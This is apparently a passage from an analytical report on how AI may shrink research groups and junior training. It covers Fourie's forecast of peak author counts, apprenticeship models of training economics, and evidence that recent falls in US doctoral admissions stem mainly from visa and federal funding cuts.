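Fourie dated the peak by estimating how fast AI is taking over research tasks. He used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a person would need for the software tasks that an AI model completes half the time. He assumed that when this length equals that of a typical research task, AI can do half the tasks in a fully automatable field, and that the share then rises towards 100%. For the share to reach 92.6%, AI would have to handle tasks 12.5 times as long as the typical one, or 100 hours if a typical task takes a person eight hours.

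He then ran 20,000 simulations with different values for b, r, the length of a typical task and the speed of AI progress. The results apply to fields with no irreducibly human tasks, and in practice to algebra and number theory and to theoretical computer science.

| Assumption about adoption | Middle estimate of the peak | Range covering 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use each new capability at once | Early 2027 | Mid-2026 to early 2028 |
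| Adoption and publication take another six months to two years | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| Adoption stops somewhere between 80% and 100% of tasks | Mid-2028, if there is a peak | Mid-2027 to early 2030 |

In the last case, about half of the simulations had no peak. According to Fourie's supplement, the chance of a peak is 11% if researchers never hand over more than 80% of tasks, 42% if they stop at 90% and 79% if they stop at 95%. Without a peak, groups in his model keep growing until adoption levels off, though on a fixed budget they would still shrink.

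The dates are the weakest part of the forecast. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its test would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on just five of those. The margins of error for the best models were very wide. Fourie's calculation needs estimates for tasks several times longer, and it assumes that progress in software carries over to proofs. He published the forecast in August 2026, before OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI may already be further ahead in mathematics than his software measure suggests. But his model implies smaller groups only once mathematicians use AI for most of their work.

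### What would prove the forecast wrong

Fourie plans to test the forecast in two stages. He will first use evaluations of AI and surveys of researchers to establish that AI does more than 75% of the tasks that software could do in these fields. He chose 75% because s* was lower than that in only 5% of his simulations. He will then collect the same leaders' papers again in the first half of 2030, along with author counts for algebra and number theory and for theoretical computer science. A peak counts only if four quarters in a row fall below it by more than chance would explain. If AI does that much of the work and author numbers have not peaked, the forecast is wrong.

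If the prediction failed, the fault could lie in the model, the link between software tasks and research tasks, the assumption that almost no work in these fields needs a person, or the use of author counts to measure group size, and the failure alone would not show which. Other findings would point to a specific error. If group size peaked in a physical field such as organic chemistry before it peaked in any of the seven fields, the predicted order would be wrong. If author numbers rose and fell more than once, that would cast doubt on the idea of a single peak, although Fourie notes that a sharp fall in the price of AI could produce a second one.

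The test can also leave the forecast undecided. If the first stage finds that AI does too few of the tasks, he repeats the exercise later. For the test to have much force, surveys of how researchers work would therefore have to measure the share of tasks that AI does, not just whether researchers use it.

Author counts may be especially misleading about jobs in mathematics. Most American doctoral students in the field support themselves by teaching, so a department could keep admitting as many of them even if their papers had fewer authors. Fourie accepts that fellowships and similar support can keep numbers above what his model implies. A peak in author counts in 2028 would show that mathematicians needed fewer collaborators, but it would be weak evidence of fewer paid places.

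## Who would train future experts if AI did the junior work?

Senior people train juniors partly because juniors do useful work while they learn. If AI did that work for less, somebody else would have to pay for the training. Universities and governments already pay for much of researchers' training, so it is less at risk than training in law firms or banks. How well it is protected depends on whether a student's pay comes from a grant, a fellowship or teaching.

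### Paying for training with work

A novice cook usually can't afford lessons from a famous chef. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, that a chef might want five million dollars to close the restaurant and teach one person. The novice can promise to pay later, but once trained he has little reason to do so. So he works in the kitchen for low pay while the chef teaches him.

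Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI does the simplest work almost for free, so novices have less to offer at the start. "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). But AI can also make a nearly trained apprentice more productive, so the master can gain more from the later years. The outcome depends on the ratio between the output of a fully trained person and that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If that ratio is above e, about 2.718, training is at least as profitable for the master as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it collapse.

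A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A trained person produces X a year, and the yearly interest rate is r. The apprentice works unpaid for T years but can leave at any time and live on what she can already produce. With s years to go, she will stay only if she can produce no more than X·e^(−rs), so the master teaches her just fast enough to keep her at that level. Her output therefore grows at the rate of interest, so each year of it has the same discounted value to the master, X·e^(−rT), and the whole apprenticeship is worth T·X·e^(−rT). That is greatest when T = 1/r, so the apprentice starts at X/e, or 37% of a trained person's output.

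If AI on its own produces less than X/e, about 37% of X, the master can run the apprenticeship as before. If it produces more, she has to bring the apprentice up to AI's level immediately, which leaves less to teach and fewer years of unpaid work. As AI improves past that point, the apprenticeship's value to her falls slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose X is 100 and the interest rate is 10%, so the best apprenticeship without AI lasts ten years. If AI can produce 50, the apprenticeship lasts about seven years and is worth 6% less to the master. If AI can produce 90, it lasts one year and is worth 74% less.

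In mathematics, AI may already be close to the level of a new doctorate. When a system can produce a result worth a thesis chapter in two hours, students below its level have little useful work to do. The ratio then depends on how much a trained mathematician adds to what AI does alone. Gowers expects good problem-solvers to get much more out of AI than weak ones, but nobody has quantified the difference.

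### A doctoral place before and after AI

Doctoral students get a stipend, so the calculation differs from that for an unpaid apprentice. The figures in the table are illustrative. A laboratory student costs her group $75,000 a year for five years, made up of $60,000 for her stipend and fees and $15,000 for her supervisor's time. The group values her work at what it would cost to get it done some other way. Some of the work is routine, such as cleaning data, and some needs judgement, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Once AI does the routine work for a tenth of the price, her routine work is worth a tenth as much to the group.

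| Year (thousands of dollars) | Cost | Value of her work before AI (routine + judgement) | Value if AI makes routine work cheap | Value if AI also doubles what her judgement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 20 (20 + 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 (40 + 10) | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 75 | 90 (60 + 30) | 36 | 66 |
| 4 | 75 | 110 (50 + 60) | 65 | 125 |
| 5 | 75 | 120 (30 + 90) | 93 | 183 |
| Total | 375 | 390 | 210 | 400 |

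Before AI, the group comes out $15,000 ahead. Once routine work is cheap, it loses $165,000, so keeping the student's place would take a subsidy of $33,000 a year, or 44% of the cost. The place would need no subsidy if AI also made the student's judgement about 87% more valuable.

Even if her judgement doubled in value, the group would wait longer to get its money back. If she left after three years, it would have spent $133,000 more than it had received, compared with $65,000 before AI. Groups might respond by taking only applicants who already have research experience.

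In the table, the student's judgement also grows at the same pace whoever does the routine work, which is doubtful. A reply in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that principal investigators will still need deep expertise, but argues that people build it by struggling with methods and data early in their careers. If so, removing the work in the first column would also lower the second, and the subsidy would have to pay for practice as well as replace lost income.

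Who pays for the student matters as much as what the work is worth. If a fellowship pays the $60,000, the group contributes only supervision, which comes to $75,000 over five years. Even after AI, the group gets work worth $210,000, so it has good reason to keep the place. About a third of American biology doctorates are funded mainly by fellowships, but the table covers only students paid from grants.

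Teaching pays for most PhD places in mathematics. Suppose a student costs $55,000 a year and teaches classes that the department would otherwise pay $50,000 to staff, so the university subsidises her by $5,000 a year. AI that proves theorems doesn't change those figures. If software that marks homework cut the value of her teaching to $35,000, the subsidy would have to rise to $20,000.

### Would future employers cover the gap?

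The group in the example loses money on training, but whoever hires the graduate gains a scientist and could pay some of the cost. Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* why that employer often won't. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm that teaches people skills they can use anywhere may lose them to a rival that paid nothing. Firms got round this by having juniors bring in revenue as they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour and recover the cost of training her before she left. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm can't recover the cost that way, and it is cheaper to hire someone another firm has trained.

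Research groups are in a similar position, because most of their graduates leave. High salaries for experts don't solve the problem either. Garicano notes that AI companies have offered leading researchers packages of up to $100 million over four years. Such offers raise the value of a trained person, but they also make it harder for whoever trained her to keep her. An employer has more reason to pay for training when rivals can't easily use the skill, for instance because it depends on equipment that only one laboratory has. Pure mathematicians don't depend on such equipment, so a company that trained them would struggle to keep them.

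Governments can pay for training when employers won't. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, so the 44% subsidy in the example would not be extreme. Governments already help pay for doctoral training through grants and fellowships, but a research grant buys results as well as training. If AI can supply the results, a funder that wants trained scientists may have to pay for the training explicitly.

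Whether employers intend to use AI instead of hiring juniors seems to depend on the kind of work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. They randomly told some managers that the work was standardised and others that it needed professional judgement. Managers told that the work needed judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. However, work that needs judgement is also the work that beginners are least able to do when they arrive.

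The same managers expected AI to reduce hiring, especially of juniors, though the survey covered only companies, not universities. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* describes how AI is changing entry-level jobs by streamlining or taking over tasks such as research, data cleanup and preliminary analysis. Firms have long used such routine work to prepare future leaders, so even those that keep hiring juniors could end up training them less.

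### Fewer places beside the best people

Training could get worse even if every junior kept a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) assumes that novices learn by working beside an expert and end up as good as that expert. In its model, experts differ in skill, and each can run only one project at a time.

In a hypothetical group of 200 experts and 200 novices, if each project needs one expert and two novices, the best 100 experts train all the novices. If AI then does enough of the junior work that a project needs only 1.25 novices, 160 experts run projects. The best 100 now train 125 novices, and the other 75 novices learn from 60 less skilled experts who previously trained no one. Output rises immediately, because AI does its tasks better than novices did and more experts are running projects. But the next generation of experts is less skilled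 than it would have been, and so are the novices it trains.

Novices would give up some of their future earnings to work with the best experts. But they can't borrow against those earnings or accept a wage below zero, so the best experts get too little in return for teaching. These experts may therefore choose AI over novices even when the novices lose more than the experts gain. This market failure comes from the novices' lack of money rather than from poaching.

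In September 2025, Ide roughly estimated that if AI automated 5% of entry-level work, long-run annual growth in American output per person would fall by 0.05 percentage points, and by 0.35 points if it automated 30%. He assumed that AI would only replace juniors and would not speed up innovation. The June 2026 revision leaves these figures out of its abstract and main text, so it is safer not to rely on them.

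The revision has a formula instead. After n periods, output with the extra automation, divided by output without it, is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − d)^(θ − 1) × (1 − d)^(θn)

Here m/h is how productive machines are compared with novices, Δ is the amount of newly automated work per project, d is the share of the novices' work that this represents, and θ measures how much better the best experts are than the rest. Ide's illustration uses m/h = 2, Δ = 0.5, d = 29% and θ = 0.5. Output is at first 68% higher than it would be without the extra automation, but this ratio then falls by 16% each period. Output is about the same in both cases after three periods, and 16% lower with the extra automation after four. Based on his discount rate, a period seems to be about ten years, so the people who gain from the automation would mostly have retired before the losses exceeded the gains. The numbers only illustrate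 the mechanism, and output still grows over time with or without the extra automation.

The result can reverse if AI saves the experts time. In the example above, the best 100 experts would again train all 200 novices if each ran 1.6 projects instead of one. Ide shows that whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how much supervision time AI saves. An extra project needs a grant as well as a supervisor, so the outcome also depends on whether research groups can raise the money to do more. In his framework, automating work that teaches nothing does not harm training, and may help if it frees experts to supervise more people.

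Ide cites evidence, none of it about AI, that where people work early in their careers matters. Economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked departments and produced less research for years. Young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. In mathematics, the students Tsimerman no longer takes on will have to learn from someone else, although he did not stop taking students to get cheaper labour.

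### When good advice discourages learning

People may also choose to learn less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community can use, from knowledge of one's own case. A chemist whose reaction fails needs to understand chemistry and to know what happened in her flask. Working out the cause herself teaches her about both, and some of what she learns reaches other chemists. If AI diagnoses the failure, she gets the answer sooner, but other chemists miss what they would have learned from her. She has little reason to consider this, since they would have received the benefit.

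General knowledge also goes out of date. Let K be the accuracy of what the community knows, L what the present generation's learning adds and D how much the world changes before the next generation. The accuracy that the next generation inherits, K′, is given by

1/K′ = 1/(K + L) + D

With D = 0.5 and L = 1, K stays at 1. If AI advice halved L and L then stayed constant, K would gradually fall to about 0.78. But K would fall further, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. As K falls, people gain less from learning, so they do less of it.

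How far shared knowledge (K) falls depends on how strongly people react to a smaller reward for learning. If a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, shared knowledge settles at a lower level. If effort is more responsive, shared knowledge can disappear, either because the community starts with too little or because AI advice is too accurate. Moderately accurate advice leaves people better off than either no advice or nearly perfect advice. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

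Research training is probably on the safer side of the threshold. A doctorate requires years of study regardless of the immediate reward, and the Stone Center notes that mandatory training limits the damage. But a student can meet the formal requirements while AI does much of the thinking, so the requirements protect learning only if somebody checks what the student has learned.

A bigger difficulty is that the basic version of the theory leaves out discoveries by AI. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce general knowledge. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but it still shrinks unless AI's contribution is very strong. In mathematics that contribution is already strong, as OpenAI's hundreds of October manuscripts show. It is less clear whether the manuscripts count as shared knowledge in the theory's sense. Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis in other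 proofs, but a student can't learn much from an argument that no one understands.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each cohort in this theory is identical and makes one decision about how much to learn, with no older people alongside it. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results about collapse. Universities have them, since a professor may teach for thirty years, and that would at least slow any decline. But generations also overlap in Ide's model, and experts there still pass on less when AI separates novices from the best of them.

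### Could AI do the teaching?

In Ide's account, experts' time is scarce because their skill is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down and novices have to watch them use it. If AI could teach that skill, it would matter much less which expert a novice worked for. The Harvard physics experiment suggests that AI can teach a known subject well when instructors have prepared the lesson. It provides little evidence that AI can teach novices to choose a research problem or recognise a suspicious measurement, where nobody can write the solution in advance.

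The 2025 version of Ide's paper considered AI assistants that give some of an expert's skill to people who never acquired it. In the paper, these assistants made up part of the loss from automation, but they also gave novices less reason to learn by doing. Both effects could easily occur in a laboratory, where a second-year student with a good assistant might run analyses that used to need a postdoc, but might also decide that learning how the analyses work isn't worth a year of effort.

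AI could replace more of the teaching in mathematics than in any other field, because mathematics supervisors teach mainly by discussing problems and arguments, whereas a biologist also has to show students how to handle cells. But if students learned mathematics mainly from AI, their teachers would no longer need them or know them well, and hiring committees rely on those teachers to say who is good.

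### What nobody has measured in laboratories

Most evidence on the loss of junior work comes from other occupations. Senior software engineers interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) said they had learned from menial tasks. One reported that AI had taken over such tasks at his start-up with no measurable loss of productivity. This fits the apprenticeship theory, because the firm has no immediate reason to give the tasks back to junior staff. Ide also points to research on surgery, in which trainees' practical skills declined after hospitals adopted robots. Surgery is closer than software engineering to laboratory work, since both require manual skill, but a robot that takes over the operation differs from software that analyses the results.

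DeBardeleben expects that laboratories will need deliberate ways of building judgement if agents take over routine work. He mentions "manual gates", steps that an organisation reserves for people so that they stay in practice.

To apply the apprenticeship theory to a laboratory, researchers would need to know what a student's early work is worth to the group and how much of that value AI has removed. Budgets record what a student costs, but not what it would have cost to get the same work done another way. Testing Ide's theory would require records of who supervises whom, to show whether the strongest groups take fewer students after adopting AI and where the other students go. Hao and colleagues' author lists show fewer junior researchers on AI papers, but not who trained the juniors missing from those papers or how they did later.

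If research groups are training fewer doctoral students because AI can do the junior work cheaply, they should cut places paid for by research grants before places paid for by fellowships, even within one department. If both fall together, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as fewer applicants. This comparison works only where research grants and fellowships have not faced different budget cuts, which currently rules out many American departments.

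## Are there fewer jobs and doctoral places, and is AI the cause?

American universities are taking on fewer new doctoral students, mainly because fewer are coming from abroad and because universities can no longer rely on federal research money. There is little evidence so far that anyone has lost a doctoral place because of AI. But most of the figures describe decisions that students and universities made before AI began to prove major theorems in 2026, so they can't show the effect of those results. Outside universities, employment has fallen among young people in some occupations where AI can do much of the work, though economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI.

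### Fewer new students, mostly from abroad

In autumn 2025, 46,264 people began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health at American universities, 9.9% fewer than a year earlier. The table combines the counts in NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) with 2025 figures from the same release, as reported in 周's *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* ("New US doctoral students plunge 10%", 2026).

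| Autumn | New students on temporary visas | New students who are citizens or permanent residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18,275 | 26,902 | 45,177 |
| 2019 | 19,348 | 27,177 | 46,525 |
| 2020 | 13,429 | 27,744 | 41,173 |
| 2022 | 20,658 | 26,758 | 47,416 |
| 2024 | 23,756 | 27,565 | 51,321 |
| 2025 | 19,915 | 26,349 | 46,264 |

Visa holders account for about three-quarters of the fall. They also account for nearly all of the growth before it, and the 2025 intake was back to roughly its 2019 size. The number of Americans starting doctorates has changed little since 2017. The 2025 figure is the lowest in that period, but only about 400 below 2022's.

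The Trump administration has targeted international students with deportations and visa restrictions (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). In 2025, 32.5% fewer visa holders started master's programmes. The number of Americans starting full-time master's degrees rose by about 7% that year, while the number starting doctorates fell by 4.4%. Master's students mostly pay their own way, whereas doctoral students need a university or a grant to pay them. This suggests that Americans still wanted to study science but found fewer paid places.

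Total doctoral enrolment nevertheless rose by 0.9% to a record 315,098, because students stay for years. Full-time enrolment grew by 2,236 in a year when 46,264 people started, so about 44,000 must have graduated, dropped out or switched to part-time study. If a similar number leave each year, total enrolment will start to fall once the intake drops by another 5%.

The number of doctoral places may already have fallen. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 members of the Association of American Universities, a group of major research universities, accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, but that can't fully explain the drop, because universities also accepted fewer Americans even though applications from Americans rose by 3%. Universities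 must also have had fewer places to offer.

The 3% rise does not necessarily mean that more Americans applied, because people who expect fewer places may apply to more universities. A poor job market may also push graduates towards a doctorate. Still, if AI were putting many Americans off research by the end of 2025, applications would probably have fallen.

The timing limits what either set of figures can show about AI. Students who started in autumn 2025 mostly applied around the end of 2024, and those accepted for autumn 2026 applied about a year later. Universities had made most of their offers before May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so AI could have affected these two intakes only through the chatbots and coding tools people already had.

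### The loss of federal money

Early in 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants, affecting about 3,800 research projects, according to *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026). By April 2026 the NIH had terminated 1,392 grants with about $539 million still unspent, 周 reports, though it later restored some of them.

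Total spending fell much less than these figures suggest. New NIH grants were running more than 40% below the previous year's level in mid-2025, but the agency had largely caught up on spending by the end of the financial year. It made about 3,500 fewer grants than its average over the previous decade, partly because of a new policy called forward funding, which pays for a whole multiyear grant at the start instead of year by year.

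The policy reduces the number of new grants without saving any money. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, each costing $500,000 a year. It supports 200 grants at once and starts 50 each year, so $75 million goes to existing grants and $25 million to new ones. If it now has to pay each new grant's full $2 million at the start, the $25 million covers only about 12 new grants. The number climbs back to 50 in the fourth year, as the old commitments run out. In the meantime, many groups miss out on a grant they would have won and might have used to hire a student.

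Competition for the remaining grants has become much harsher. At the National Cancer Institute, which is part of the NIH, the success rate for applications fell from about one in 10 to one in 25. If the outcome of each application were independent, a scientist's chance of winning at least one grant from five applications would have fallen from 41% to 18%.

Universities also have to plan for cuts that may never come. The administration proposed cutting the NIH by 39% and the NSF by 55% for the 2026 financial year, and wanted to cap what the NIH pays towards universities' overheads. The NSF's 2026 budget fell by only 0.9%, but the administration then proposed a 54.7% cut for 2027. A department that admits a doctoral student promises to support her for five or six years. Miller and Smith write that some universities now require departments to have enough money from grants or other sources before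 admitting students. Universities are also supporting students whose own grants were cancelled, using money that would have paid for new students.

Miller and Smith work for the universities' association, which lobbies for federal research money and so has an interest in blaming a lack of it. But individual universities give similar reasons. *Princeton's Graduate School Will Extend Fewer Offers to Applicants* (Bonette, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said Princeton cut the number of offers in most of its graduate programmes because of "uncertainty around Princeton's budget and research funding". A university might also find it easier to blame its budget than to admit that it needs fewer students, though.

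Cuts at Georgetown University give some independent evidence that AI is not the cause. According to the student newspaper The Hoya, after the university ordered reductions, chemistry cut its doctoral admissions by 25%, biology by more than 20% and history by more than 25%. Historians work mostly with texts, which AI handles well, while chemists and biologists have experiments to run. If AI were behind the cuts, the laboratory subjects should have cut admissions by a clearly smaller percentage than history, and they didn't. But each department admits only a handful of doctoral students, so one place more or less changes the percentages a lot.

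In physics and astronomy, the fall seems to be mostly among international students. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found that 55% of doctoral departments made fewer offers to international students for autumn 2026 than the year before. In 41% of graduate departments, both applications from abroad and offers to international students fell. Changes in offers to American students were fairly evenly spread, with no general decline.

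The University of Arizona spent its own money to protect its doctoral places, keeping total admissions steady for autumn 2026 and admitting more Americans, according to Smith's university press release, *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*. We would expect this if money were limiting the number of places. But this is one case, and the university chose to publicise it.

Postdocs, especially in biology, depend more on federal money than doctoral students do. The number of postdocs fell from 2020 to 2022, then recovered. In 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared, NCSES counted a record number, 6.1% more than in 2023, so AI tools had not prevented universities from employing more postdocs. The funding cuts came afterwards, and the young biomedical scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues surveyed in 2025 had become much less likely to plan on staying in academia.

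### Two mathematics departments stop admitting students

George Washington University stopped admissions to its mathematics doctorate for 2026–27, along with its doctorates in clinical psychology, anthropology, human paleobiology and political science. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a news report that the university blamed financial difficulties, refunded application fees and offered to consider applicants for master's degrees instead.

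Doctoral students in mathematics at George Washington University (GW) live mainly on teaching assistantships, as they do in most American departments. GW normally supports them for at least five years in return for about 15 hours of teaching work a week. In the *Update on the FY27 Budget* (2026), GW's leaders wrote that they expected enrolment to fall further, partly because competitors were recruiting undergraduates whom GW had already admitted. Fewer undergraduates would mean less money for assistantships, which they partly fund, and less need for teaching assistants.

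George Washington University's mathematics department says on its *PhD in Mathematics* page that fully funded places will return for autumn 2027. The pause began before AI's most famous results in mathematics and is due to end after them. If AI had caused the pause, the reverse would have happened.

Dartmouth College's case is less clear. In November 2026 it announced that it would admit no doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28. The programme usually takes seven to nine a year. 封面新闻's *"感到震惊"，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026) ("Top university suspends mathematics doctoral admissions") reports that the department's professors learned of the decision on 6 November, more than a month before the application deadline. The college will not read the applications it has already received. Current students keep their stipends, insurance and five-year funding guarantees.

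Dartmouth says it paused admissions because its Faculty of Arts and Sciences is reviewing the department and wants to reconsider how it uses its resources for graduate education. It has not said when the review will end or when admissions will resume. The department's chair, Dimitrios Giannakis, told students that he didn't expect the college to reverse the decision. D'Agostino (2026) reports in *It Is a Small Math Program* that the college is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending. She earned her doctorate at Dartmouth and opposes the pause.

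An anonymous professor in the department gave *China Science Daily* several reasons for the decision. The first was weaker federal support for theoretical research, together with the college's new priorities, which include interdisciplinary work and applications of AI. The professor also said that AI now challenges the traditional doctorate, in which students learn to pose questions and prove results independently, because it can produce some breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can understand them. The professor thinks administrators want to know why the college should keep such a programme.

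On this account, AI threatened the programme in two ways. It raised doubt about whether training people to prove theorems is still worthwhile, and it competed for money, since a college that wants to expand AI and its applications has less to spend on pure mathematics. Competition for money could reduce the number of mathematicians even if AI never proved a theorem, and it would be hard to detect by measuring what AI can do. But the account comes from one professor who, as far as is known, did not take part in the decision.

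The professor's remaining reason was cost. Dartmouth spends at least $500,000 over five years to train each doctoral student in mathematics, by the professor's estimate, though 封面新闻 cautions that it is unclear what the figure includes. On that estimate, not admitting one cohort of eight would save about $4 million over five years, or $800,000 in the first. The college would have to spend some of this on people to teach the classes those students would have taught. Skipping one cohort would make little difference to a $50 million target, but permanently closing the programme would eventually save about $4 million a year.

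The timing of Dartmouth's decision fits an AI explanation better than the timing of GW's. Professors heard about it a month after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, though two weeks before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But other universities have recently paused doctoral admissions in subjects where AI has had no comparable success. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Temple University Pauses Admissions to Its Doctoral Program in African American Studies* (2026) reports that Temple will admit no one to nine liberal-arts doctorates in the same year as Dartmouth's pause. WBUR's *BU suspends PhD admissions in humanities fields next academic year* (2024) reported that Boston University had suspended admissions to several doctorates in the humanities and social sciences. That was in November 2024, before both the federal cuts and AI's first major theorems.

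Small programmes are also more likely to close for a whole year. Michigan State University paused its doctorates in astronomy and in mathematics education. Amy Ralston, an associate dean, told the student newspaper The State News (2025) that the college needed to admit five to ten fewer students, which could be a small programme's entire intake. Dartmouth's usual seven to nine places are within that range. A large department can save as much by admitting 20 students instead of 28, and few people outside it will notice.

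Dartmouth's pause will remove about eight doctoral places, while the United States awards about 2,100 doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year. The pause itself therefore has little effect on the number of mathematicians. It would matter more if other universities were about to do the same, but there is no evidence of that yet.

### Young workers outside universities

Most new mathematics doctorates who take an American job other than a postdoc now leave academia, so whether people pursue a research career also depends on the alternatives in the wider job market. The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026). According to Rost and Stephany's summary, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen substantially in occupations with high AI exposure relative to less exposed occupations, with no similar gap among experienced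 workers.

The comparison with experienced workers only partly rules out a general slump in the exposed occupations. A slump would hurt experienced workers too, but employers facing a downturn often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job most.

Working from home may explain part of the gap. Rost and Stephany cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do remotely. When they accounted for both AI exposure and remote work, the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakened. Remote work may reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less help. Arntz and colleagues (2026) considered both remote work and the recession in Germany. They found a small negative link between AI exposure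 and employment among people in their twenties, but it could have been due to chance, and they mainly blamed the recession.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a large effect on juniors in particular. Ando and colleagues (2026) examined online job advertisements in 110 economies and found that they fell in occupations more exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates.

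Fairlie and Wu's findings could be consistent with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Suppose 100 graduates would normally become programmers and 100 would become teachers. If firms hire only 85 programmers and the other 15 graduates become teachers, employment in the exposed occupation falls by 15% but nobody is unemployed. Those 15 may still be worse off, because they trained for something else. Comparing the two occupations makes the fall in programming look larger than 15%, because the number of teachers has risen by 15%.

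Entry-level jobs may also change without disappearing. Westby and colleagues (2026) found that advertisements for junior software jobs fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, and that advertisements for the remaining junior jobs required more experience and more problem-solving and communication skills. If research groups did the same, they might keep their postdoc positions but expect new postdocs to arrive with skills the groups used to teach.

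Rost and Stephany surveyed German managers, who expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers as well as beginners. The researchers had predicted that the managers would expect more hiring of experienced workers. So the managers do not expect AI to replace beginners' jobs with an equal number of jobs for experienced workers. Their forecasts may be no better than those of the sceptics who misjudged AI in mathematics.

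The National Student Clearinghouse reported in October 2026 that enrolment in American computer science programmes had fallen. Students may well be avoiding a subject whose entry-level jobs AI is changing. But computer science attracts many students from abroad, so a drop in their numbers may also explain part of the fall. The number of new visa holders in master's programmes had already dropped by a third the year before. A fall among American undergraduates would be better evidence of an effect from AI than a fall in the total.

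### How to tell AI from the other causes

In the United States at the moment, fields where AI can do most of the tasks differ from fields where it can do few in other ways that affect the number of places. Simply comparing how many places each group lost would therefore be a misleading way to judge AI's effect.

Differences in the share of students who come from abroad can distort comparisons between fields. In 2025, the number of new doctoral students on temporary visas fell by 16.2% and the number of others by 4.4%. If those rates applied in every field, a field where half the new students came from abroad would shrink by 10.3%, and a field where a fifth did would shrink by 6.8%. Mathematics would be close to the first field, since people on temporary visas earned 51% of its doctorates in 2024. Its decline would be several percentage points larger than the second field's even without any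 effect from AI, and the difference could be mistaken for one. Counting only American students would avoid most of this problem.

Funding can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Mathematics is more exposed to AI than biology but relies less on research grants. A researcher could write the percentage change in a field's places as

change = a + bG + cE

where G is 1 if grants pay many of the field's students and 0 if they don't, E is 1 if AI can do much of the field's work and 0 if it can't, and a is the change that affects every field. The effect of the funding cuts is b, and the effect of AI is c. The table uses invented values of a = −2, b = −10 and c = −5.

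| Change in places | Grants pay few students | Grants pay many students |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do little of the work | −2% | −12% (for example, cell biology) |
| AI can do much of the work | −7% (for example, pure mathematics) | −17% (for example, computer science) |

In this example, AI added five percentage points to the fall in mathematics places. Comparing mathematics only with cell biology could wrongly suggest that AI protects students, because mathematics lost fewer places. The comparison works only within a column, between fields that lost similar amounts of money. Mathematics should therefore be compared with a subject whose students are also paid mainly to teach but where AI can't yet do much of the work, and biology with a field that lost as many grants but needs less laboratory work.

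Grant losses and AI may also reinforce each other. A group that loses a grant might start using AI because it can no longer afford a student. Places in fields with many grants and high AI exposure would then fall by more than 17%, and researchers would have to add a term for the combined effect to their model. It would make little sense to ask what share of the loss is due to AI, because neither cause would have had the same effect alone.

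Fields also had different trends before 2025. The test would have to allow for those, as Fourie's study of team sizes did, so it would need counts of doctoral places in each field from well before ChatGPT. It would also need enough universities that a pause like Dartmouth's, which cuts a department's intake to zero, didn't dominate the results.

Comparisons with other countries could help separate the effect of AI from that of the federal cuts, since students almost everywhere can use the same AI systems but only the United States has had these particular cuts. If mathematics departments in countries with stable science budgets also reduced their doctoral places from 2027, while their biology departments did not, AI would be a much more likely cause. Universities such as Arizona that replaced lost federal money could provide a similar comparison within the United States.

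These comparisons will take time. The first students to apply after AI began proving major theorems will start in autumn 2027. NCSES published its count for autumn 2025 in November 2026, so on the same timetable it will publish the count for autumn 2027 in late 2028. Application figures will come sooner, and might show a change in what students want before universities change what they offer.

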